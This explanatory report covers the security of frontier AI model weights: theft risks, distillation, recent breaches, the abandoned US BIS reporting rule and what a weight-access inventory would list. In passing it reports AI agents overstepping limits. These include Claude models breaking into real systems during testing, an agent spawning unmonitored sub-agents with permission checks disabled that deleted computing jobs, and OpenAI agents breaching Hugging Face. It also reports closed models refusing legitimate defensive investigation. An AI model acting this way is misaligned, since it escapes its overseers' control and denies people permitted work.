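# Reporting how frontier AI model weights are protected against theft

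## What are model weights, and what does it mean to disclose their security?

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the count in the billions. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's answers are good, and the final weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has them, plus the fairly short program that applies them, can run the model on their own machines and change it.

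Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the American companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. The weights are valuable enough to attract thieves, and governments have begun to ask how well the companies protect them. A company that answers is making a security disclosure, which tells someone outside the company who owns the weights, who holds copies, who can access them, and which cyber and physical protections keep everyone else out. The open questions are who should receive this information, how detailed it should be, and whether it would be more useful to a government than to a thief.

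The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. (A trillion is a round number for illustration; Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models.) So a thief might copy the weights over a network or carry them out of the building. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta lists both digital attack and physical access as ways to steal them.

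### What a thief gains, and what he still lacks

The obvious gain from stealing a model's weights is avoiding the cost of training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering for a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

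The thief also gains control over the model, which matters more for public safety. A developer restrains a closed model by training it to refuse certain requests and by running filters and account checks on its own servers. Someone who steals the weights avoids the filters and account checks, and can alter the weights to remove the trained refusals. *AI Security Priorities* warns of a thief who strips out the safeguards and then redistributes the unrestrained model at scale. When Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned their accounts. CBS News attributes this in part to Claude running on a system that Anthropic oversees. If those people had been using a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have seen their questions and would have had no accounts to ban.

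*AI Security Priorities* says that stealing a model's weights could give the thief years of technological advantage. That seems to be the upper end of the range, because a frontier company needs more than weights. Two terabytes of weights do not fit in the memory of any single AI chip, so running even one copy takes a group of expensive chips, and serving millions of users takes data centres full of them. The thief also lacks the staff who know why the model behaves as it does and how to train a better one. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to the next version.

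These gaps matter more to some thieves than to others. A government with its own data centres and AI laboratories lacks little except the later versions, and it can train the stolen model further. A criminal gang lacks nearly everything, but it can sell the file or post it online, and the risk then depends on who obtains it.

### Copying a model without taking its weights

People also use the word "theft" for practices that don't involve taking the weights. The most common is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another model's outputs. The distiller sends the target model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a problem when a competitor does it in violation of the terms of service.

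In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing so. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If spread evenly, that is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd from one busy customer. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a US House of Representatives committee. These are accusations by commercial rivals, and Computer Weekly notes that the American firms themselves face widespread complaints of training on other people's data without permission.

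Even perfect weight security does not prevent distillation, in which someone uses a model as a customer and trains another model on its outputs. The distiller gets only an approximation of some of the original model's abilities, and still needs computing power and a model to train. A detailed description of a developer's weight security therefore doesn't show how exposed the developer is to distillation, and distillation on an industrial scale doesn't mean that the weights were stolen.

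Criminals use a cruder method, which incident responders at Google call "LLMJacking". They steal a paying customer's login credentials and run the model on the customer's account. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the responders found fraudulent charges that passed $100,000 in a single day at some victims and reached $1 million in total at others. The model stays on the provider's machines with its filters in place, and the intruder loses access when somebody revokes the credentials, whereas access to a copied weights file can't be revoked.

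In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the model's weights. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K3, for example, and anyone may download, run and adapt them. Safeguards are then no more effective than after a theft. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that on an open-weight model they are "effectively meaningless". More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, nonetheless urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need capable models too. In a recent case that supports their argument, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because closed models misidentified the work as an attack and refused to help.

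Even if open release is defensible, theft is alarming for two reasons. First, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones. Second, a developer that plans to publish weights can test the model with publication in mind, or hold it back, while one that planned to keep the weights private may have relied on safeguards on its servers. The same report warns that stolen closed weights could bring the risks of open ones "potentially without any of the mitigations".

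### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it listed other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. In October 2026, Reuters referred more loosely to "few known cases".

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an engineer accused of planting it, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. This is an alleged case of an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or helps a thief. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that the first forensic reviews found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or taken weights.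 Investigators could not read the encrypted data on the device, so this finding rests on other evidence.

The second episode concerns Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the one it discovered on 6 October, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. In the other, on 23 and 24 October, they broke into an outside cloud provider and through it reached Fireworks' development machines. On 9 November Fireworks confirmed that the earlier breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The Russian business magazine Инк and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, go further and list model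 weights among the compromised data.

This incident probably does not break the clean record for frontier models. The coverage does not make clear whose models the intruders reached, or whether they copied them or only had access to them, and "incomplete" could mean half-trained models or fragments of finished ones. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. If the other customers did much the same, the loss would be customised versions of public models. That would still be a theft of weights, and unpleasant for the owners, but much less serious than the loss of a leading closed model.

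Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October but did not say publicly until 9 November that models were among the things affected. For the five weeks in between, the public record wrongly showed no breach affecting models.

The gap could also be longer, or permanent. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has to notice the copying itself among all the legitimate traffic. An owner who does notice may decide not to tell anyone, out of concern for how investors and customers would react. A thief who works for an intelligence service will not announce it either. In all these cases, the public record looks the same as if no theft had happened.

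The lack of confirmed thefts is still some evidence that none has happened, and its strength depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Let *d* be the probability that a theft, if there was one, would by now be public and confirmed. Hearing nothing is certain if there was no theft and has probability 1 − *d* if there was, so it multiplies the odds of a theft by 1 − *d*. If companies notice half of all thefts and 40% of those become public and confirmed, *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and someone who thought a theft was 10% likely should lower that only to about 8%. If *d* were 0.9, they should lower it to about 1%. These figures are invented, since outsiders know neither the detection rate nor the disclosure rate, but they show why "no confirmed cases" reassures only people who already trust the companies to detect a theft and report it.

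Detection may be unreliable, at least against the best attackers. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3 on the five-level scale of weight protection devised by the research organisation RAND. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta explains that the rating suggests defences that can deter criminals but may not stop a state-backed operation. If that is right, the companies are least able to stop state-backed thieves, who also have the best reasons to keep a theft secret.

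### Three duties that people confuse

People who call for action on weight security tend to conflate three separate obligations that a law, contract or voluntary promise might impose.

A duty to protect requires a company to keep its weights safe to some standard. A company with weak security violates this duty even if no one ever tries to steal the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, had this duty in mind when she told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a ..." (quoted in Gupta).

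A duty to describe requires a company to tell somebody what its protections are, but does not by itself require them to be good. A company that reports weak protections accurately and on time has fully complied, and one that reports nothing has not, however strong its protections are.

A duty to report a breach applies only after an incident, and it has little effect unless the company notices the incident. A company that monitors its systems badly will therefore have less to report. Fireworks' notice of 9 November, the kind of document such a duty produces, reached customers after the damage. A description of how Fireworks separated its development machines from customers' data would have been useful before October.

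In the calculation above, a duty to report raises the chance that a company discloses a theft it has noticed. A duty to protect makes theft less likely and, if the standard includes monitoring, makes the company more likely to notice one. A duty to describe security helps outsiders estimate the chances of theft and of detection, and perhaps shames a company into improving its security, but it doesn't directly change either chance.

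The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some developers have publicly committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. These voluntary commitments name the attackers a company intends to stop, but people easily mistake such promises for descriptions of protections that already exist.

### Who hears the answer

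How much a company can safely disclose about its security depends on who will read it. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including customers, journalists, researchers, competitors, and potential thieves. A careful company will therefore keep it general, but a careless or boastful company can use the same general language to conceal weak security.

A confidential report goes to an authority that must keep it secret. The report can name sites, suppliers and known weaknesses, and the authority can compare one company's answers with another's, or with what its intelligence services know about the attackers. The public has to trust that someone competent reads the report. A company can also combine confidential and public reporting by giving the authority the full document and publishing a redacted version, with the sensitive passages removed.

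In a third-party audit, someone from outside the company examines its systems and reports whether its claims about them hold. The auditor's conclusions can be published while the details stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about this kind of outside assessment of leading AI companies, covering both security and safety practices. The idea has support inside the industry. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. Readers of an auditor's conclusions cannot see how thorough the examination was, or how much the auditor depends on the company for future contracts.

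Within a few weeks, Fireworks addressed all of these audiences. It published a notice, informed law enforcement, and brought in the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which was there to investigate rather than audit but had similar inside access. It also wrote to a fourth audience that disclosure schemes can easily overlook, the affected customers who had placed their data and models on its machines. By its own account in Greig, Notion heard of the incident on 2 November but did not learn until 6 November that intruders might have reached its customers' data.

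## What did the first US reporting scheme ask for?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that build the largest models. The reports had to cover "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them (Federal Register, 2023).

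The clause applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It covered companies that were developing such a model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. Besides the weights, they had to report on their training activities, including how they protected a training run from tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. A separate clause made anyone with a very large computing cluster report its existence, location and computing power.

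The scheme required companies to describe how they protected model weights, but it didn't require them to protect the weights. The clause on training refers to protection against "sophisticated threats", but the clause on weights doesn't mention any kind of attacker, so a company could have listed its defences without saying which attackers it expected them to stop.

### The survey of January 2024

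Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

The public heard only vaguely about the survey. On 29 January, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", but it did not mention a survey or model weights. In September, after BIS had described the survey in a proposed rule, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that the January statement appeared to refer to that survey.

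BIS doesn't seem to have published the questionnaire, but a comment letter from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 members, gives some idea of its contents. SIIA (2024) complained that the benchmarks the survey collected were imperfect measures of general performance and that its questions overstated the role of outside evaluators in decisions to release a model. It also disliked the focus on a "pause" in development or deployment. SIIA did not discuss any question about who held the weights, perhaps because the companies had no objection to such questions or didn't want to discuss them in a public letter.

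### Who would have had to report

BIS then proposed replacing the single survey with an ongoing requirement to report every quarter. It published the proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

Either of two activities would have triggered the duty. One was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second and which had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second for AI training. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Real training falls well short of the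 theoretical maximum, and at an assumed 40% of it the run would take about a month.

BIS kept the order's temporary threshold for general-purpose models but changed the one for clusters. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits a second. BIS raised the minimum link speed, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the single-site condition, which would bring in clusters spread over several buildings. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but BIS left those models to a separate survey.

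BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Zero was plausible because, according to BIS, the training threshold was above what "all or virtually all models in use" had needed.

A company that merely ran a copy of another developer's frontier model would have had to notify BIS only if it also had a large enough computing cluster. That would probably have covered the big cloud providers, but a smaller contractor could have held a copy of the weights without having to report it, and BIS would have learned of that copy only through the developer's answers.

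### One report, from notice to last answer

A company with relevant activities to report would email BIS a short notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. The notice would identify the activities under way and those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would provide the details about weights in its answers.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a developer planned to start a training run above the threshold on 1 September. The run falls within the six months from 15 April to 15 October, so it belongs in the April notice. BIS sends its questions on 1 May, and the company has 30 calendar days, until 31 May, to answer. On 10 June BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete, perhaps because they leave out a data centre. The company then has 14 days, until 24 June, to send a corrected version. On 1 July BIS asks what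 a sentence means. The company must reply within seven days, by 8 July, unless it asks for an extension.

The exchange has taken 84 days, and the next quarterly notice is due a week later. It could take longer, because the draft sets deadlines for the company but none for BIS. BIS could send its questions at any time and, as long as the answers remained incomplete, could keep demanding corrections, allowing another 14 days for each.

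Asking about the next six months works well for training runs that companies plan early. If the same developer decided in May to begin another large run in June, BIS would first hear of it on 15 July, after the run had started. BIS could take even longer to learn of a theft. If someone copied the weights on 2 June, after the company had sent its answers, the draft would set no deadline for the company to report it. The July notice would list training runs and clusters, so BIS would learn of the theft only if it then asked a question that covered it.

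A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters. If it filed its last notice in April 2025, it would send the seventh confirmation in January 2027.

The draft is inconsistent about what the company would confirm. In the explanatory part, BIS describes a statement that nothing has changed since the last report, but the regulatory text requires only a statement that the company has no reportable activities, meaning large training runs or new clusters. A developer that gave a contractor a copy of its weights, without training anything, would have had to report this under the explanation but could have left it out under the regulatory text. This was a real gap in a scheme meant to show who possesses the weights, though BIS could have closed it with a few words in a final rule.

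### The missing questions

The draft lists four topics that the questions "must address, but may not be limited to", without giving the questions themselves. Three of the topics repeat the order's clauses on training, weights and red-team tests almost word for word, and the fourth covers other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS would send the questions, with instructions on the form of the answers, only after a company had notified it.

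The draft defines "model weights" but not ownership or possession. It also does not specify how precisely a company would have to describe its access controls, guards or suppliers, so either a brief answer or a very detailed one could have met the requirement, depending on the instructions.

Leaving the questions out of the rule meant that BIS could revise them as attacks changed without a new rulemaking each time. It also avoided publishing a list of very specific questions that might hint at what the government worries about. But nobody outside BIS and the companies could judge whether BIS was asking the right things. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade body, wanted BIS to develop the standard questionnaire through an open consultation (CCIA, 2024). It said it wanted predictability for its members, but the consultation would also have let independent security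 experts point out missing questions.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law about reporting on AI models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Act also lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. BIS relied in particular on a sentence that extends this power to "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base".

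BIS therefore had to explain why defence supply required the information. It argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government had to know how many American companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether a hostile actor could disable or manipulate them. On this account, the government wanted to know about a developer's cybersecurity partly as a prospective customer. BIS mentioned theft later and only briefly, saying that the information would help the government ensure "adequate safeguards" against the theft or misuse of models by foreign adversaries and others.

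Critics thought this stretched the law too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Act is traditionally about boosting production, stockpiling, and getting priority for tangible goods, and that the order's disclosure requirements were unrelated to those goals. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns against the use of emergency powers, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the use of the Act an abuse and said AI was not an emergency that could justify it.

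The claim about emergencies seems the weaker of the two. The passage BIS quoted gives the president discretion to collect whatever is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and it doesn't mention an emergency. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) also says that presidents have used the Act routinely, and gives the example of Donald Trump controlling exports of medical goods and increasing production of critical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. That precedent only partly supports the government's case, because it concerned physical goods, which Mercatus says the Act is for.

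BIS's own surveys of defence-related industries, which ask companies about topics such as supply chains, finances and research, were a closer precedent. The January 2024 survey looks much like one of these. The proposed rule is harder to compare to them, because it would have used a power to perform "studies" to impose an indefinite reporting duty that included safety tests. BIS argued that AI changes fast enough to need an "ongoing assessment". It is hard to say whether a court would have accepted this.

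The Act also forbids publication of what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The trade associations still asked how BIS would keep the submissions safe, and SIIA and CCIA objected to sending them by email.

### What the commenters asked for

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, supported the rule but thought it would give BIS too narrow a view, because the drafted reports covered only one quarter's activities and plans for the next six months. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed that a company's first report summarise all the safety and security measures in place up to that date, and that each later report summarise what had changed.

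The proposal makes sense because a change is hard to interpret without a baseline. A company might report that 50 fewer employees can copy its weights. That is a large improvement if 60 people had this access before, but a small one if 2,000 did. BIS might have replied that it already had a baseline for some companies, since those that had fully answered the January survey needed to report only additions and changes. It could also have asked newcomers for a full description in its first set of questions. The institute's version would have made that description a requirement of the rule, so that it didn't depend on the survey's questions or on what officials remembered to ask later.

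Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them. This would have shortened the wait for news about what the models could do, but it would not have covered a theft.

He also proposed a confidential channel through which employees could report to BIS directly, in case their company's report was misleading. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS likewise asked for a voluntary route for staff and third parties. The draft had no independent check on the companies' descriptions. BIS could notice a missing answer, but a false answer that was complete and confident would have been much harder to detect. An employee who worked with the weights every day might recognize that it was false.

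The business groups mostly accepted that companies should report but disputed how often. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. All three thought BIS had underestimated the work, which it put at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. Spread over 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber said a report would involve lawyers and the teams that run the computers, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand.

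All three were probably right that two weeks was too little for a first report, although none offered its own figure. The Chamber also mistook 333 hours for BIS's maximum for each company. BIS estimated 5,000 hours in total and expected at most 15 companies to report, so 333 hours is the lowest average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The case for annual reports is weaker for weights. A developer can open new data centres, change cloud providers and train another model within a year, so a report on who holds its weights could be badly out of date before the next one arrived. A company with nothing new to report could send BIS a simple notification, so quarterly reporting would have required the most work when there was the most to report. CCIA and the Chamber had a better complaint, though BIS could have fixed the problem with one sentence. They said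 the draft did not make clear whether a company must keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported and was still using.

### Revocation, and a rule left hanging

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In a December 2025 order, he called the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

BIS had not finalized its proposal when the order was revoked, and it does not appear to have done so since. The proposal's formal status is less clear. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces a list from Commerce's spring 2025 agenda that still includes the reporting rule, under the heading "Final Rule Stage". This doesn't show that anyone was working on the rule, because the publication describes the list as covering proposed, final and completed rules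 but gives completed ones no separate heading. The entry could mean that the rule was pending or that Commerce had finished with it.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the information but did not by itself remove BIS's power to collect it, because BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under it. A later administration might therefore be able to ask the same questions without a new statute, although it would face the same objections about the Act's scope.

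No one seems to have published the survey's findings either. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), it called the survey a "pilot" and gave no results, not even the number of companies that had answered. Confidentiality explains why BIS would not publish an individual company's answers. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a summary, such as how many developers kept their weights with an outside cloud provider, though with so few companies even a summary might have revealed one company's answers.

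The Trump administration later made a different request of frontier model developers. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary.

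## What would a report on ownership, possession and access contain?

To know whether a model's weights are safe, a government has to find out who owns them, who holds copies, and who can read or use those copies. If a developer kept the only copy on its own computers, the answer to all three would be the developer, but commercial models are more spread out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as through Anthropic's direct service. BIS's 2024 draft did not define "ownership" or "possession", so a company with this arrangement could have answered in several ways.

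### Who owns the weights

Ownership is a matter of law and contract. The developer normally claims title to the weights, but copyright may not cover numbers that a computer calculated. If it doesn't, the claim rests mostly on trade-secret law and on agreements with staff and partners. Other parties can have rights without owning the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a requirement in emerging US procurement standards for "irrevocable government use rights", which would let an agency keep using a model even if the vendor objected. The paper treats this as effectively a demand for open weights. That seems too strong, because a right to use a model needn't include a right to receive the file.

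Owning shares in a developer gives an investor no claim on the weights themselves, but a contract with an investor or commercial partner could include a licence to the model, a veto over its sale, or a right to a copy if the company fails. New York's ownership filings concern who owns the developer, so they might not reveal such a clause. A useful report would list everyone who could lawfully demand a copy of the weights, now or later.

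The report would also cover foreign control, whether through an investor who can appoint directors or, less obviously, through the company that runs the computers. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits an organisation that uses somebody else's model, and finds that its contract can fix where the data are stored while foreign law still affects who can reach them. The same could happen to weights stored in one country on machines run by a company from another.

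### Who holds a copy

Possession means custody of a copy, whoever owns it. A list of copies starts with the training cluster, which holds the finished weights and usually many checkpoints, the snapshots engineers save during training so that they can resume after a crash. It also includes copies on the machines that serve customers, copies held by cloud partners, backups, and any fine-tuned or compressed versions. Good security practice creates more copies. For example, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, by the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises keeping an encrypted archive copy of every release.

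The report would need to list unreleased models as well as commercial products. In February, Anthropic reported that none of its internal-only models was more capable than Opus 4.6. By August it had an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A thief would presumably prefer Model 2, and no customer could have told the government that it existed.

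Outside evaluators may or may not belong on the list, depending on how they test the model. Some tests need only a connection to the developer's servers, while others, such as retraining the model to see what it can be made to do, may require a copy of the weights. A report should specify which arrangement applies, and shouldn't assume that a connection alone is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, broke into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured.

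### Who can get at them

There are several levels of access. Someone who can read the weights can usually copy them. Someone who can alter them may be able to sabotage the model without taking anything. A customer can only query the model, which means sending it a question and receiving an answer.

People can also gain query access without authorization. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these models, the powerful Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks, and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. A good report would include these contractors, because their access was a real failure of control, but would count them separately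 from engineers who can copy the weights, to avoid exaggerating the danger of theft.

A report should also count the people who could get access to the weights, because the number who have it today leaves them out. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve each request for access. The count should therefore include the people who can make such requests, the people who can approve them, and the administrators who could change the approval rules.

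AI agents also have access, through permissions that a person has given them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's blog post, recounts a case from the company's second risk report. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company's monitoring covered none of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. A table of people with access would have shown the whole group as one employee.

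### One company's model in another company's account

The three answers differ most clearly in the cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region where Bedrock operates, and AWS staff own and run these accounts. After a developer delivers its model, AWS copies it into the account, which the developer can't access. This protects customers because the developer can't read their prompts or the model's answers.

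AWS writes that it copies the developer's "inference and training software" and doesn't mention weights. But the software is useless without them, so the account must contain the weights or be able to load them. The developer would then own weights that AWS possesses. AWS would decide which engineers can enter the account, and customers could only query the model. The isolation that protects customers also keeps the developer out of the account, so the developer can't check for itself who has read its weights and would have to rely on whatever reports or audits AWS has agreed to provide.

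Responsibility for security is harder to determine. AWS publishes a "shared responsibility model" in which it protects the infrastructure and the customer using an AI model protects its own content and settings. This arrangement leaves out the AI model's developer, so the developer's terms with AWS are presumably in a private contract.

Anthropic counts the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the six types of attack it plans for, and it uses technical controls to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. However, it excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its current protections should stop, and defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether an insider has to be its own employee. If the term includes AWS's engineers, Anthropic's current protections aren't meant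 to stop a group of people it neither hires nor supervises. If it doesn't, Anthropic's protection against them depends largely on AWS. One sentence in a confidential report could clarify whether the term includes them. This will matter more with time because, according to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers of uneven security maturity.

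### An invented inventory

In this invented example, a developer has one flagship model, two cloud hosts and one outside evaluator. On 1 March the developer fills in the table below. "Legal holder" means the company whose account or premises contain the copy, even if another company owns the weights.

| Copy | Location | Legal holder | Encryption state | Key holder | People with read access | Last review |
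|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Host A, training account | Developer | Encrypted on disk | Developer | 14 | 12 January |
| 40 earlier checkpoints | Host A, research account | Developer | Encrypted on disk | Developer | 60 | None |
| Backup | Developer's vault | Developer | Encrypted | Developer, at another site | 3 | 2 February |
| Compressed version for the developer's own service, up to 2,000 copies at once | Host A, two regions | Developer | Encrypted on disk, readable in memory | Developer | 22 | 12 January |
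| Full version sold through Host B, up to 500 copies at once | Host B, three regions | Host B | Encrypted on disk, readable in memory | Host B | Not known | Not known |
| A customer's fine-tuned version | Host B, one region | Host B | Encrypted on disk, readable in memory | Customer, with permission for Host B to use the key | Not known | Not known |
| Evaluator's copy | Evaluator's premises | Evaluator | Encrypted on disk, readable during tests | Evaluator | 5 | 20 February |

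The row for checkpoints is probably the worst. Checkpoints from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, yet 60 people can read them and nobody has ever reviewed the list of who has access. A report that covered only the final weights would have put the number of people with access at 14.

The known figures add up to 104, but the same person may appear in several rows. The developer's own staff number between 60, if everyone else on its lists is also among the checkpoint readers, and 99, if nobody appears twice. Adding the evaluator's five gives 65 to 104 people, plus an unknown number at Host B. "Not known" is a useful entry because the government then knows to ask Host B.

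The difficulty of compiling the table depends on how the developer stores its models. AWS's *Model inventory management* describes two ordinary approaches for business customers. In one, each team keeps its models in its own account with its own register. In the other, all the models go into one shared account. The developer can read the list off one register if it uses a shared account, but otherwise somebody has to gather the registers, and any model a team forgot to register will be missing from the total.

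Anthropic has published a simpler inventory. It groups the company's models into categories and names the services that run each category, including the AWS clouds for secret and top-secret government work. Anthropic wrote it to assess how risky the models are, so it has no columns for copies, keys or people. It also lists "Direct service from Anthropic", which identifies the seller but not the building. The inventory does show that a company can name its cloud partners in public. The more sensitive columns could go to an authority in confidence.

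*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for safety reporting in general. Only governments would learn about a developer's dependencies, such as who sponsors its computing power, while other participating developers and independent experts would also see descriptions of its security standards. The invented table contains both kinds of information, so under this scheme the developer would have to split it before anyone outside government saw it.

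### What counts as a copy

Filling in the table requires decisions that the words "ownership" and "possession" don't settle.

It is safer for a report to count encrypted copies of the weights and name whoever holds the key. A company might argue that an encrypted file is only noise, so whoever holds it doesn't possess the weights. But that holder could recover the weights by getting the key later, and a common type of key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write down by hand. Sometimes the report would need to name more than one party. For example, AWS lets customers encrypt a fine-tuned Bedrock model with their own key, but they must give Bedrock permission to use it, so both can decrypt the model.

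*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more extreme arrangement called model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would work only in approved environments unless an oversight body released the key. The developer would then possess a file that it couldn't freely use, but it would still have to report the file because, by the paper's own account, locking doesn't prevent misuse inside the company.

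Derivatives, the models made by changing another model, raise the question of when a changed copy becomes a new model. Product names don't reliably show whether two models are different. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Fable 5 has broader filters around it. A thief who stole the weights of one would therefore have the weights of both.

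Comparing the files themselves is more reliable but too strict. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is the same for identical copies and almost certainly different if a single number has changed. It would match Fable 5's weights to Mythos 5's, but it would not match a model to its compressed version. Compressing a trillion parameters from two bytes each to half a byte shrinks the file from 2 terabytes to 0.5, and the smaller file may still do most of what the original could. A better test is what someone who stole only that file could do with it. By this test, the compressed version counts as a copy, but a small file of fine-tuning changes doesn't count on its own because it needs the original weights to work.

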